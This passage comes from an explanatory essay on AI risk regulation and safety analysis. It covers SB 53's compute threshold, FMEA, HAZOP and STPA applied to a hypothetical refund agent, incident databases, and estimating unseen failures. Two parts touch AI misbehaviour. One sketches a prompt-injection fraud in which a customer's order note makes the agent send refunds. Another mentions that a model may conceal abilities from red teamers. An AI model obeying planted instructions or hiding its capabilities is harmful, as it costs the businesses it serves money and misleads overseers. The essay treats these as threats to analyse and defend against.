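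The three-ton line also used weight as a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure. Anyone with a weighbridge could tell whether a vehicle was over the line. Weight was a sensible guide to whether a vehicle would crack a bridge, but a much worse one to whether it would run somebody over.

### A cut-off measured in computing power

California's SB 53 relies on a proxy of the same kind. Its duties concern "frontier models", which the law defines, according to the National Law Review, as foundation models trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The text in AGORA includes in this count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves and improve it at particular tasks. New York and Illinois take the same approach.

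The law's requirements also depend on how general a model is and how much revenue its developer has. A "foundation model" has to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the law however much computing power went into it. A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a model above the computing-power cut-off doesn't have to write a safety framework, but it must still publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents.

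The legislators had practical reasons for choosing computing power as the measure. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the state must consider when it reviews the definitions, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does well on all three. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, and an outsider can estimate the same thing from the size of a data centre. But these criteria only concern how easily people can apply a definition, and one that meets them all can still select the wrong models. Using computing power to identify dangerous models also assumes that models trained with more of it are more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. For years the first assumption held well enough to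 make the cut-off a reasonable bet.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure seems to count the same kinds of training as the law does. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that it includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

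Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded SB 53's threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer with duties under the law, but those duties apply only to its models above the threshold. Anthropic may well apply its safety framework to its other models too, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

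The underlying cause is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, an effect that Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures by comparing models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them. A fixed cut-off therefore moves in terms of what models can do. If a given ability takes C operations today, and better methods divide that by g every year, then after t years it takes

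C / gᵗ

operations, and it drops below the legal line once t is greater than log(C / 10²⁶) / log g. Suppose a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today, and that g is 3. (Both figures are invented.) Next year the same ability takes 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law still applies. The year after, it takes 5.6 × 10²⁵, and a developer can build an equally dangerous model without triggering any of the law's duties. The crossing comes after about a year and a half.

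The definition can also become too broad, as the law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), when the law was new. As computing power gets cheaper and investment grows, more developers may cross 10²⁶ with models that are nowhere near the frontier. Lawmakers usually discuss the choice of a cut-off as a trade-off. For example, Maldonado writes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a line drawn too broadly burdens fairly harmless models, while one drawn too narrowly has the opposite problem. When a proxy drifts away from its target, a state can have both problems at once. Raising the number would exempt the harmless models but also miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

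The count also leaves out the computing power that a developer or customer uses to run the model after training, although a model that works on a problem for a day can often do things it can't do in a minute.

A measure other than a count of operations might help, but the obvious replacements also have problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure generally means a stronger model. It tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, because it reflects gains from more efficient training methods. But Kaplan, responding to the proposal, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend at all on reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what they know about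 writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could respect a limit on loss and still produce a much more capable model by extending reinforcement learning.

Regulators could instead test directly for dangerous abilities. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an early version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" before amendments folded the term into the definition of catastrophic risk. Testing abilities measures the danger much more directly than arithmetic does. However, a developer can't run the test before training the model, outsiders can't easily check it, and two competent testers may disagree about the result. The measures that are easiest to administer tend to be the least direct, so legislators have to give up some ease of administration to measure the danger more directly, or the reverse.

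California at least requires its Department of Technology to consider each year whether the definition still picks out models and developers at the frontier, but the department can only recommend a change. The same amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, so the legislature must approve any new threshold. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a defence of the law from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, says the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date.

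The legislators seem to have knowingly chosen to regulate models by how much computation they took, rather than by how dangerous they are. They wrote their reasons into the law and included a yearly check. So although the cut-off at first resembles the substitution Howell describes, it is closer to the three-ton limit of 1896 than to the flag requirement of 1865.

### Replies to Howell

A rule doesn't have to cover every danger to be worth having, as the limit on double refunds showed. If a flag kept some horses from bolting in 1870, it was useful even though it did nothing about the engine's carbon emissions. Howell could answer that rules use up attention and delay useful technology, and that people relax once a rule exists. These drawbacks are real, but they vary in size, so someone has to estimate them for each rule. Having to publish a document costs a company with $500 million in revenue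 very little, while limiting every car to 4 mph would cost a great deal.

Howell's distinction between risk and uncertainty also supports her conclusion less directly than it seems to. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines government scientists who tell the head of their agency that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm, but that they can't put a precise number on it. He argues that policymakers should address such risks now. An official who waited for the number would in effect be treating the risk as zero until then. This reply works for dangers that people can describe but not measure. Howell's argument is stronger for dangers that nobody has described, which Tokson's reply does little to address.

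Malcolm Murray, who also worked on SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, thinks the AI industry has borrowed too little from older fields. In AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), he gives four features of AI risk and matches each with a field that has dealt with it:

| Feature of AI risk | Field that shares it | What AI developers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
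| It changes every few months | Finance | One named person responsible for each type of risk, meeting as a committee |
| It often involves an adversary | Cybersecurity | Separate estimates of the attacker's strength and the defence's strength |
| It takes many forms | Management of large companies | Both an internal and an external audit team |
| It falls on society, not just on the developer | Environmental protection | Assessments that combine several kinds of harm and weigh different kinds of evidence |

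Murray is selective about what to borrow. For example, he advises against taking techniques from nuclear power, because reactor technology changes slowly. Howell objects to regulators who use proxies from other technologies simply because they know them. Murray's approach is a good answer to her, since he chooses tools based on a specific resemblance between the older problem and the new one. If the shop applied the cybersecurity method to its refund agent, it would ask who would attack the agent, what they stood to gain and how good the defences were. It would probably identify hidden instructions as a threat within an hour.

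The record of these fields is more mixed than Murray's article suggests. Banks had risk committees before 2008 and still badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices. Finance and cybersecurity also learn from frequent losses that are painful but survivable, and this way of learning is of limited use to someone worried about a single catastrophe. Murray shows that organisations can manage risks that change quickly and involve opponents, but not that they can tell how much risk their lists have missed.

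To avoid badly aimed rules, safety engineers work out how a failure happens before choosing what to do about it. The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) examines whether the popular guardrail metaphor is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of AI, especially general-purpose models. Engineers put a real guardrail at the bend where cars leave a mountain road, and choose its height and strength for the vehicles and speeds they expect there. An AI policy that promises "guardrails against fraud" doesn't specify how the fraud would happen or what the safeguard would have to withstand.

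A fraud against the refund agent through hidden instructions takes four steps. A customer writes an instruction in an order note, the agent reads the note, the agent follows the instruction as if it came from the shop, and the payment system sends the money. The shop could intervene at any step. It could limit notes to fifty characters, filter out anything that looks like a command, train the agent to ignore instructions in notes, or require the payment system to check each refund against a record of returned goods. Writing out the steps shows what each safeguard is for and how it could fail. A fraudster may fit a command into fifty characters or disguise it from the filter. The check against returned goods doesn't depend on how the agent was fooled, so it also stops some frauds nobody has invented yet.

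The method starts from a listed failure, so it can't reveal failures missing from the list. But it does make safeguards unrelated to any failure harder to adopt. It would have ruled out the delivery signatures, because none of the four steps involves a delivery.

### Questions to ask of any rule

Someone judging a rule can ask which failure it is supposed to prevent, how it would do so, what evidence suggests it would work, and what result would show that it targets the wrong danger. The answers differ widely even among rules that look equally sensible.

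| | Red flag, 1865 | California's computing cut-off | £200 cap on refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure it should prevent | Horses bolting when they meet a steam engine | None directly; it selects the models whose developers must publish and report | Very large wrong payments in one conversation |
| Mechanism | Someone walks ahead, warns riders and stops the engine | Computing power stands in for ability, and ability for danger | The payment system refuses the transfer |
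| Evidence | Experience with large, noisy engines | Past models trained with more computing power were usually more capable | Staff can try to exceed the cap |
| Sign that the aim is wrong | Covered vehicles that don't alarm horses; injuries with other causes | Frontier models below the line; ordinary models above it | Heavy losses from many small refunds |

The cut-off only selects models, so it can't make anyone safer unless the duties attached to it do. A duty to publish depends on people outside the company, who have to read the document, notice a weakness and have some way of getting it fixed. If no one at the state agency has time to read the frameworks, even a perfectly chosen cut-off won't prevent harm.

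People often skip the last question, and it is most useful when regulators answer it in advance. California could decide, for instance, to replace the cut-off if more than a quarter of the year's most capable models fall below it. Without a figure like that, each exception looks like an isolated case. The state may already have had a different kind of warning. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought it was a mistake to narrow it.

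Regulators are likely to hear about a definition that is too broad much sooner than one that is too narrow. In the 1890s, an overly broad definition hurt carmakers and their investors, who lobbied Parliament until the definition changed. When a definition is too narrow, the companies it leaves out have no reason to complain, and the people it fails to protect may not know they are at risk until someone is hurt.

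## Searching for failure modes that nobody has listed

The shop's staff missed the "cancel everything" failure because they made their list by thinking of things that might go wrong and stopping when they ran out of ideas. Engineers who work on chemical plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems search more methodically and find many failures that a brainstorm would miss. But no method can show that a list is complete, because an analyst always starts from a description of the system, and a failure can come from something the description leaves out.

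Analysts can list nearly all the failure modes of a very simple machine. A ticket barrier with three on-off sensors and a gate that is either open or shut has 16 possible states, and an engineer can check every one, though that check would miss a passenger who climbs over. An AI agent takes in free text, so nobody can check every input. Its errors can also compound as it acts on its own earlier decisions, which is one reason *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls such agents particularly challenging for risk management.

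### Three methods applied to the refund agent

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The team divides the system into components, asks how each could fail, and traces the effect on the whole. For AI agents, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) offers a starting list drawn from failed runs, with failures grouped under reasoning, control flow (the order of steps and when to stop) and action. Part of the shop's worksheet might look like this:

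| Part | How it fails | Effect | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Returns another customer's order | Refund goes to the wrong person | Only the £200 cap |
| Language model | Doesn't have the returns policy in front of it | Refunds goods the shop doesn't take back | Only the £200 cap |
| Control loop | Doesn't stop after a refund goes through | Agent tries to pay again | Payment system rejects a second refund |
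| Payment system | Sends the money but reports an error | Agent tries to pay again | Payment system rejects a second refund |

The worksheet shows that nothing checks whose order the agent is looking at, and the shop could fix that in an afternoon. The language model's failures are harder to list. A pump can fail in a few ways, such as leaking, jamming or running backwards, but a model can misread a request in about as many ways as there are requests. The team could correctly write "misunderstands the customer", but that wouldn't help them find the sentence that makes the agent refund six years of purchases. FMEA is also a poor way to find failures in which every part works.

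In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team starts from what the system is supposed to do and combines each quantity that matters with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Combining "more" with the number of orders refunded leads the team to ask how the agent could refund more orders than the customer meant. Somebody would probably suggest a vague request, and the shop would find the "cancel everything" failure before any customer typed those words. "Late" leads the team to consider a refund that takes ten days. The customer may give up waiting and ask the card company to reverse the charge, so the shop pays twice. The payment system's check for second refunds doesn't prevent this, because one of the payments goes through the card company.

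A HAZOP team examines only the quantities it chooses and looks for departures from the intended behaviour. If the shop intends the agent to reject any claim without a photograph, blind customers may lose money even though the agent does exactly what its designers wanted. The team would not find this problem by using the guidewords unless it had already questioned the intention. With a general-purpose model, the team has no single intention to start from.

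Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for unsafe interactions between parts that are working properly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its four steps. First, the analysts define the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Third, they list control actions that could be unsafe, for example if taken at the wrong moment or not at all. Fourth, they work out what could cause each one.

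Suppose the shop's manager adjusts the agent's instructions every week in response to customer complaints. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses will complain, but those it overpays will not. The manager therefore sees only one kind of error, makes the agent a little more generous each week, and loses more and more money. An FMEA team would find no broken part, because the agent follows its instructions, the complaints system records every complaint, and the manager responds sensibly to the evidence. An STPA analyst would ask what feedback the manager gets. The analyst would also ask what information the employee who checks refunds above £100 gets. If the employee sees only the agent's summary of the case, a customer who has fooled the agent has probably fooled the employee too.

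Researchers have started to use STPA on frontier AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case and identified causes that less structured methods may miss. He recommends it as a check on existing practices such as capability thresholds. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that an adapted version of STPA can reveal sources of harm in both the development and operation of an AI system.

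An STPA analyst can still overlook whatever is not in the diagram, such as the forum where fraudsters trade tips. The method is also laborious, and *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that experts' subjective opinions can make safety analysis in general inconsistent or biased. Language models could do some of the work with less human effort, but then someone has to analyse the language-model tool as well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool of this kind and found hazards such as a report being emailed while it still contained unresolved errors.

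Companies could use all three methods today, with some adaptation. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk management standards already describe several such techniques, but engineers designed them for bounded, predictable systems, so they are harder to apply to frontier AI. Mylius wrote in 2025 that the frontier companies did not describe in detail any structured approach to finding hazards, and SaferAI likewise gave them near-zero scores for finding new kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that the companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to what it has access to and where people use it. The refund agent's hazard comes almost entirely from its access, since the same model without the payment system could only promise people money.

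Ziosi and colleagues treat the neglect of access and deployment as poor implementation, which companies could correct with methods they already have. They class unknown risks and complex interactions as a mismatch between frontier AI and established risk management. People who think risk management is unsuited to AI can find support in this classification, as can people who think it is suitable but companies apply it badly.

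### Red teams, taxonomies and incident databases

In open-ended exercises, red teams search without a worksheet. They may find failures that no analyst would have derived from a diagram, but they tend to find the kinds that suit their skills. Security specialists testing the refund agent would probably try hidden instructions and never notice that the agent is slightly harsher with customers who write poor English. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the testers' imagination and assumptions limit these exercises, and that a model may conceal abilities from them.

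Taxonomies, which are organised lists of known risks, help because they remind people of dangers outside their own field. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier researchers who recommend taxonomies to reduce blind spots but warn that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. A team that has considered every heading in a long taxonomy will feel thorough, even though it has only checked risks that the compilers already knew about.

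Incident databases record what has happened, so they can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. Most rely on news reports, and news coverage is selective. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that harms such as growing dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. Entries can also contain too little detail for developers to learn from or act on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, for which the database recorded the cause as "distributional bias".

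Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising count of AI incidents may mean that people report more of them, that more people use AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. The two matching entries for 2024 covered two cases, and the 12 for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, and nearly all of the increase came from a few entries that each covered many conversations. The 2025 count may well be closer to the truth, but comparing it with the 2024 count doesn't show how fast the problem grew.

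*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the reporting of AI failures over time. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, a database will increasingly miss common failures.

### Estimating how much a log has missed

An analyst who can't finish a list can sometimes estimate how much is missing from it. Ecologists do this with species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies for two years and caught 118 species only once and 74 only twice. So many rare catches suggested that he had missed many other species. The statisticians Good and Toulmin later found a way to predict the number of new species in a second period of the same length. Their method adds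 the number of species caught once, subtracts the number caught twice, adds the number caught three times, and so on. For Corbet's data, it predicts 75 new species.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species. Suppose the refund agent's log contains 200 wrong payments from 100,000 conversations, and staff sort them into 40 types. Eighteen types appear once, nine appear twice, and the other 13 account for the remaining 164 payments. (All these figures are invented.)

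Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

types seen once / failures in the log = 18 / 200 = 9%

If someone deletes one of the 200 log entries at random, there is an 18 in 200 chance that it was the only example of its type, and so would have been new to a person who had seen only the other 199. The next failure has about the same chance of being new to someone who has seen the full log. Since 200 failures occurred in 100,000 conversations, the shop should expect about 18 failures of unlisted types in the next 100,000. Nobody at the shop had estimated this risk when they followed the five stages of risk management.

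The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of unseen types:

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 18² / (2 × 9) = 18

This follows from assuming that all the rare types are equally rare and that each appears λ times on average in a log of this length. The numbers of types that appear zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The shop's log has half as many types seen twice as seen once, so λ/2 is 1/2 and λ is 1. The number of types that never appeared should therefore equal the number that appeared once, which is 18. If some of the rare types are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, which is why Böhme calls Chao's figure a lower bound.

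The log therefore contains at most about 69% of the types (40 of 58), though those 40 types account for about 91% of failures. According to a formula in Böhme's paper, if the shop waits for another 200 failures, it should see about 11 of the 18 missing types, and the chance that the next failure is of a new type should fall from 9% to about 3%. Ecologists advise against predicting much beyond that point, which is twice the original sample size.

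These estimates are noisy. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the same calculation to help developers decide when software is ready for release. The paper calls the result a conservative upper bound because it overstates the risk on average, but a single estimate can still be too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true figure in only 57% of trials, so a shop that treated its 9% as a ceiling could easily be wrong.

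The estimate also depends on how staff keep the log and define the types of failure. They have to record every occurrence, because a bug archive that merges duplicates contains each defect once and would produce an estimate of 100%. If they put all 18 one-off failures under "misunderstood the customer", the estimate would fall from 9% to zero even though the agent hadn't changed. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that the log can't record. A log of wrong payments, for example, will never contain a leak of customers' addresses. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

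The most important assumption is that future failures come from the same mix as past ones. The supplier's new models and the fraudsters' new methods make this assumption false, just as they made last year's fraud rate a poor guide to this year's. A new use for the agent does too. If the shop lets it handle warranty claims, new types of failure become possible, and the old log contains no information about how common they will be.

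The estimate also leaves out severity. A 9% chance that the next failure is new could mean a 9% chance of losing £5 or of exposing every customer's bank details. For a disaster that has never happened, the log contains no cases to count.

Two red teams can make a similar estimate from the overlap between their findings. Suppose one team finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the failures that the second team found, so its 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain to be found. This works only if the teams search independently. If both learned from the same taxonomy, they will find the same easy failures and conclude that few are missing.

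An estimate of unlogged actions can be wrong without any sign of it in the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this kind of estimate on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. In one simulation, the logs lost certain hard-to-see actions a fifth more often than other actions. The 95% confidence interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, instead of the intended 95%, though it was barely wider than it had been without this difference in loss rates.

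### The minefield argument

Some critics think AI developers should have to estimate what they have missed even when there is nothing to count. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published the review in a series that presents its authors' own views.

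They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person would avoid the mines they can detect, improve their detector, and find a way to avoid stepping on mines they can't detect yet. In their judgement, most of the frameworks attempt the first, a few make some progress on the second, and the third is largely absent.

Collman and colleagues' best example concerns persuasion. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive models because the company considered this ability "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues reply that a developer may reasonably leave out a risk it has shown to be small, but not one whose size it doesn't know. This particular gap has since narrowed because signatories to the EU Code of Practice have to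 assess harmful manipulation, but that requirement adds one known risk to the list and does nothing about risks nobody can detect.

One proposal is for developers to estimate the chance that they failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, that their tests missed one, and that their safeguards won't work, as well as the total risk that remains. Developers would also state how much risk they are willing to accept, and stop if the estimated total exceeds that level.

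Any such number would be partly a guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision. Collman and colleagues accept that the numbers may be guesses, and cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. NASA's history supports both sides. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Seeing only the managers' figure would have been worse than seeing no figure. But the physicist Richard Feynman could expose the disagreement during the investigation because both groups had given numbers. A published estimate of missed risk is useful mainly because outsiders can ask how the developer arrived at it.

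### Acting on a danger nobody can name

A developer might argue, much as Howell does, that nobody can act on an unspecified danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework instead promised to keep identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues object that a danger can do harm before anyone has identified it, just as a scorpion can kill an explorer who has never heard of scorpions.

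But some safeguards, like the £200 cap, limit damage whatever its cause. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists several such strategies, including building a system to be stronger than necessary, making it fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread. The EU Code's safety margin is a version of the first. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that didn't reveal everything the model could do, and users who find ways around the safeguards.

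The shop could use the same approach. It could leave a margin by setting its daily refund budget well below what it can afford to lose. It could have the payment system alert staff whenever refunds reach twice the usual daily total, whatever the reason. And it could keep enough trained employees to switch the agent off and handle claims by hand for a month. Keeping those employees costs money even if nothing goes wrong, so a company that hasn't planned for a stop may not be able to afford one. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training.

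These measures answer the objection for the refund agent, because the shop can count and limit the money it refunds. It is much less clear what a developer should measure when a model advises millions of strangers, or how large a margin is enough when nobody knows how far a model's ability might exceed its test results. Monitoring and stopping also come too late if the first failure is irreversible. The developer's objection is therefore strongest where the possible harm is catastrophic and hard to measure, which is also where Collman and colleagues most want developers to be willing to stop.

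### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a process called dark speculation for making estimates about events that have never happened. One group writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. An agency publishes the story with the estimates, and the writers begin another. Each round describes an event that had not been imagined before. The paper's analysis favours keeping the two groups independent, which makes sense because someone who has spent weeks describing a disaster may come to think it probable.

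Their model is a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. One year's scenario was a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the time, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings it covers there.

The expected yearly loss from each imagined event is its yearly probability multiplied by its cost. If the writers imagine an AI-caused power failure with a yearly probability of 1 in 500 and a cost of £5 billion, it adds £10 million a year to the total. If an analyst working without this process had a one in four chance of thinking of the same event, their estimate would leave out £7.5 million a year on average. The process can also reduce an estimate, because a disaster that sounds likely in outline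 may look much less likely once someone has to describe each step that leads to it.

The method probably works better for estimating losses than probabilities. The government programme asks insurers mainly about losses, so it offers little precedent for estimating probabilities. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters would have to estimate the probability of a broader class of attacks, and their answer would depend on how they defined that class. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check" on the estimates. Their model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which won't happen if all the underwriters share a mistaken belief about what AI can do.

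The final sum covers only events that have happened or that someone has imagined. An analyst who has never speculated about scenarios might at least suspect that the sum leaves out a lot. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate how much is missing.

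## What testing can establish about a system

Testing can reveal failures nobody anticipated, because testers run the system and count what goes wrong. If a shop runs its refund agent through 10,000 conversations and checks every payment, it will notice a wrong payment whether or not anyone had thought of the cause. A clean result is therefore evidence about both anticipated and unanticipated failures, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

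### The rule of three

Suppose every conversation has the same probability p of ending in a wrong payment, whatever happens in the others. The probability that n conversations all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

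p ≈ 3 / n

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. A death rate of 2% would still produce no deaths in 100 operations 13% of the time. The approximation is reliable only for more than about 30 trials. After five trials without a death, it gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

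For a model with a billion uses a day, even a long series of clean tests leaves room for many failures:

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last row requires as many trials as the model's users would carry out in three days.

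These figures are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such ceilings in later decisions to be conservative may make worse decisions. It is "better to be candid than conservative", the article advises, which means using everything one knows about the likely rate. Suppose the shop's human clerks make a wrong payment in 1% of conversations, and the agent has made none in 200 test conversations. The agent's ceiling is 1.5%, so a manager who treats it as the actual rate will keep the clerks. But a manager who thought every rate equally likely before the tests should now expect a rate of about 0.5%, which favours the agent.

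### How little a clean record predicts

An assessor who starts with every failure rate equally likely can also calculate what a clean record predicts. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m trials will be clean too is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A system that has passed a number of tests without a failure has only about an even chance of passing the same number again without one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about periods of operation for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A model that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through a day of a billion uses without one.

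*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects the related mistake of treating three as a limit on the number of failures still to come. The rule limits the underlying failure rate, and the actual number of failures can be higher or lower than that rate implies. If all rates are again assumed equally likely before testing, the chance of four or more failures in the next n trials is 1 in 16, which is more than the 5% people would expect.

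These predictions are pessimistic partly because they give no weight to the possibility that a system never fails, which is a reasonable possibility for some systems. Suppose an engineer who has read every line of a ticket barrier's program thinks there is an even chance that it has no faults, and that if it does have one, every failure rate is equally likely. After 10,000 clean tests, the engineer can be 99.99% sure that the program is faultless. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a short article looking back on their earlier paper, explains that methods for removing and ruling out bugs support the claim that software is perfect, but don't directly support any particular failure rate. This argument is little help with AI models. A model usually generates its words partly at random, and almost any output has some small probability, so nobody can start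 from an even chance that the model is perfect.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft designers sometimes need software that fails less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, considered a stricter requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*: at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but they add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

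Fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the fitted trend held, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs were removed. But each successive bug causes failures less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

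Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together in about 3 of every trillion runs. Running once a second, the system would then fail about once in 100 million hours. If failures aren't independent, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. They report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Developers who have one AI model check another's work also risk shared errors, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

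Butler and Finelli's argument needs some adjustment for AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and many of the harms people worry about can occur in a one-minute conversation. A million short trials may cost less than one flight test. Butler and Finelli recognised a similar exception for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each needs only 16 days of testing. But their argument still applies almost fully to an agent that works on one project for weeks, because each trial also takes weeks.

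Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers must either accept a requirement loose enough to test or give up measuring whether the software meets it. In 2011 they said that many readers had credited them with a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone could demonstrate, such as 1 in 10,000, but they had set no such limit. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the available evidence, and how much testing somebody will pay for.

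In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that tests can't establish a low enough upper limit on the failure rate for avionics, but questions whether the software must be that reliable. The software can be less reliable if something outside it stops a failure from becoming an accident. The shop's £200 cap works this way, and staff need far fewer tests to establish that the cap holds than to show that the agent never makes a mistake.

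### Deciding whether a run was clean

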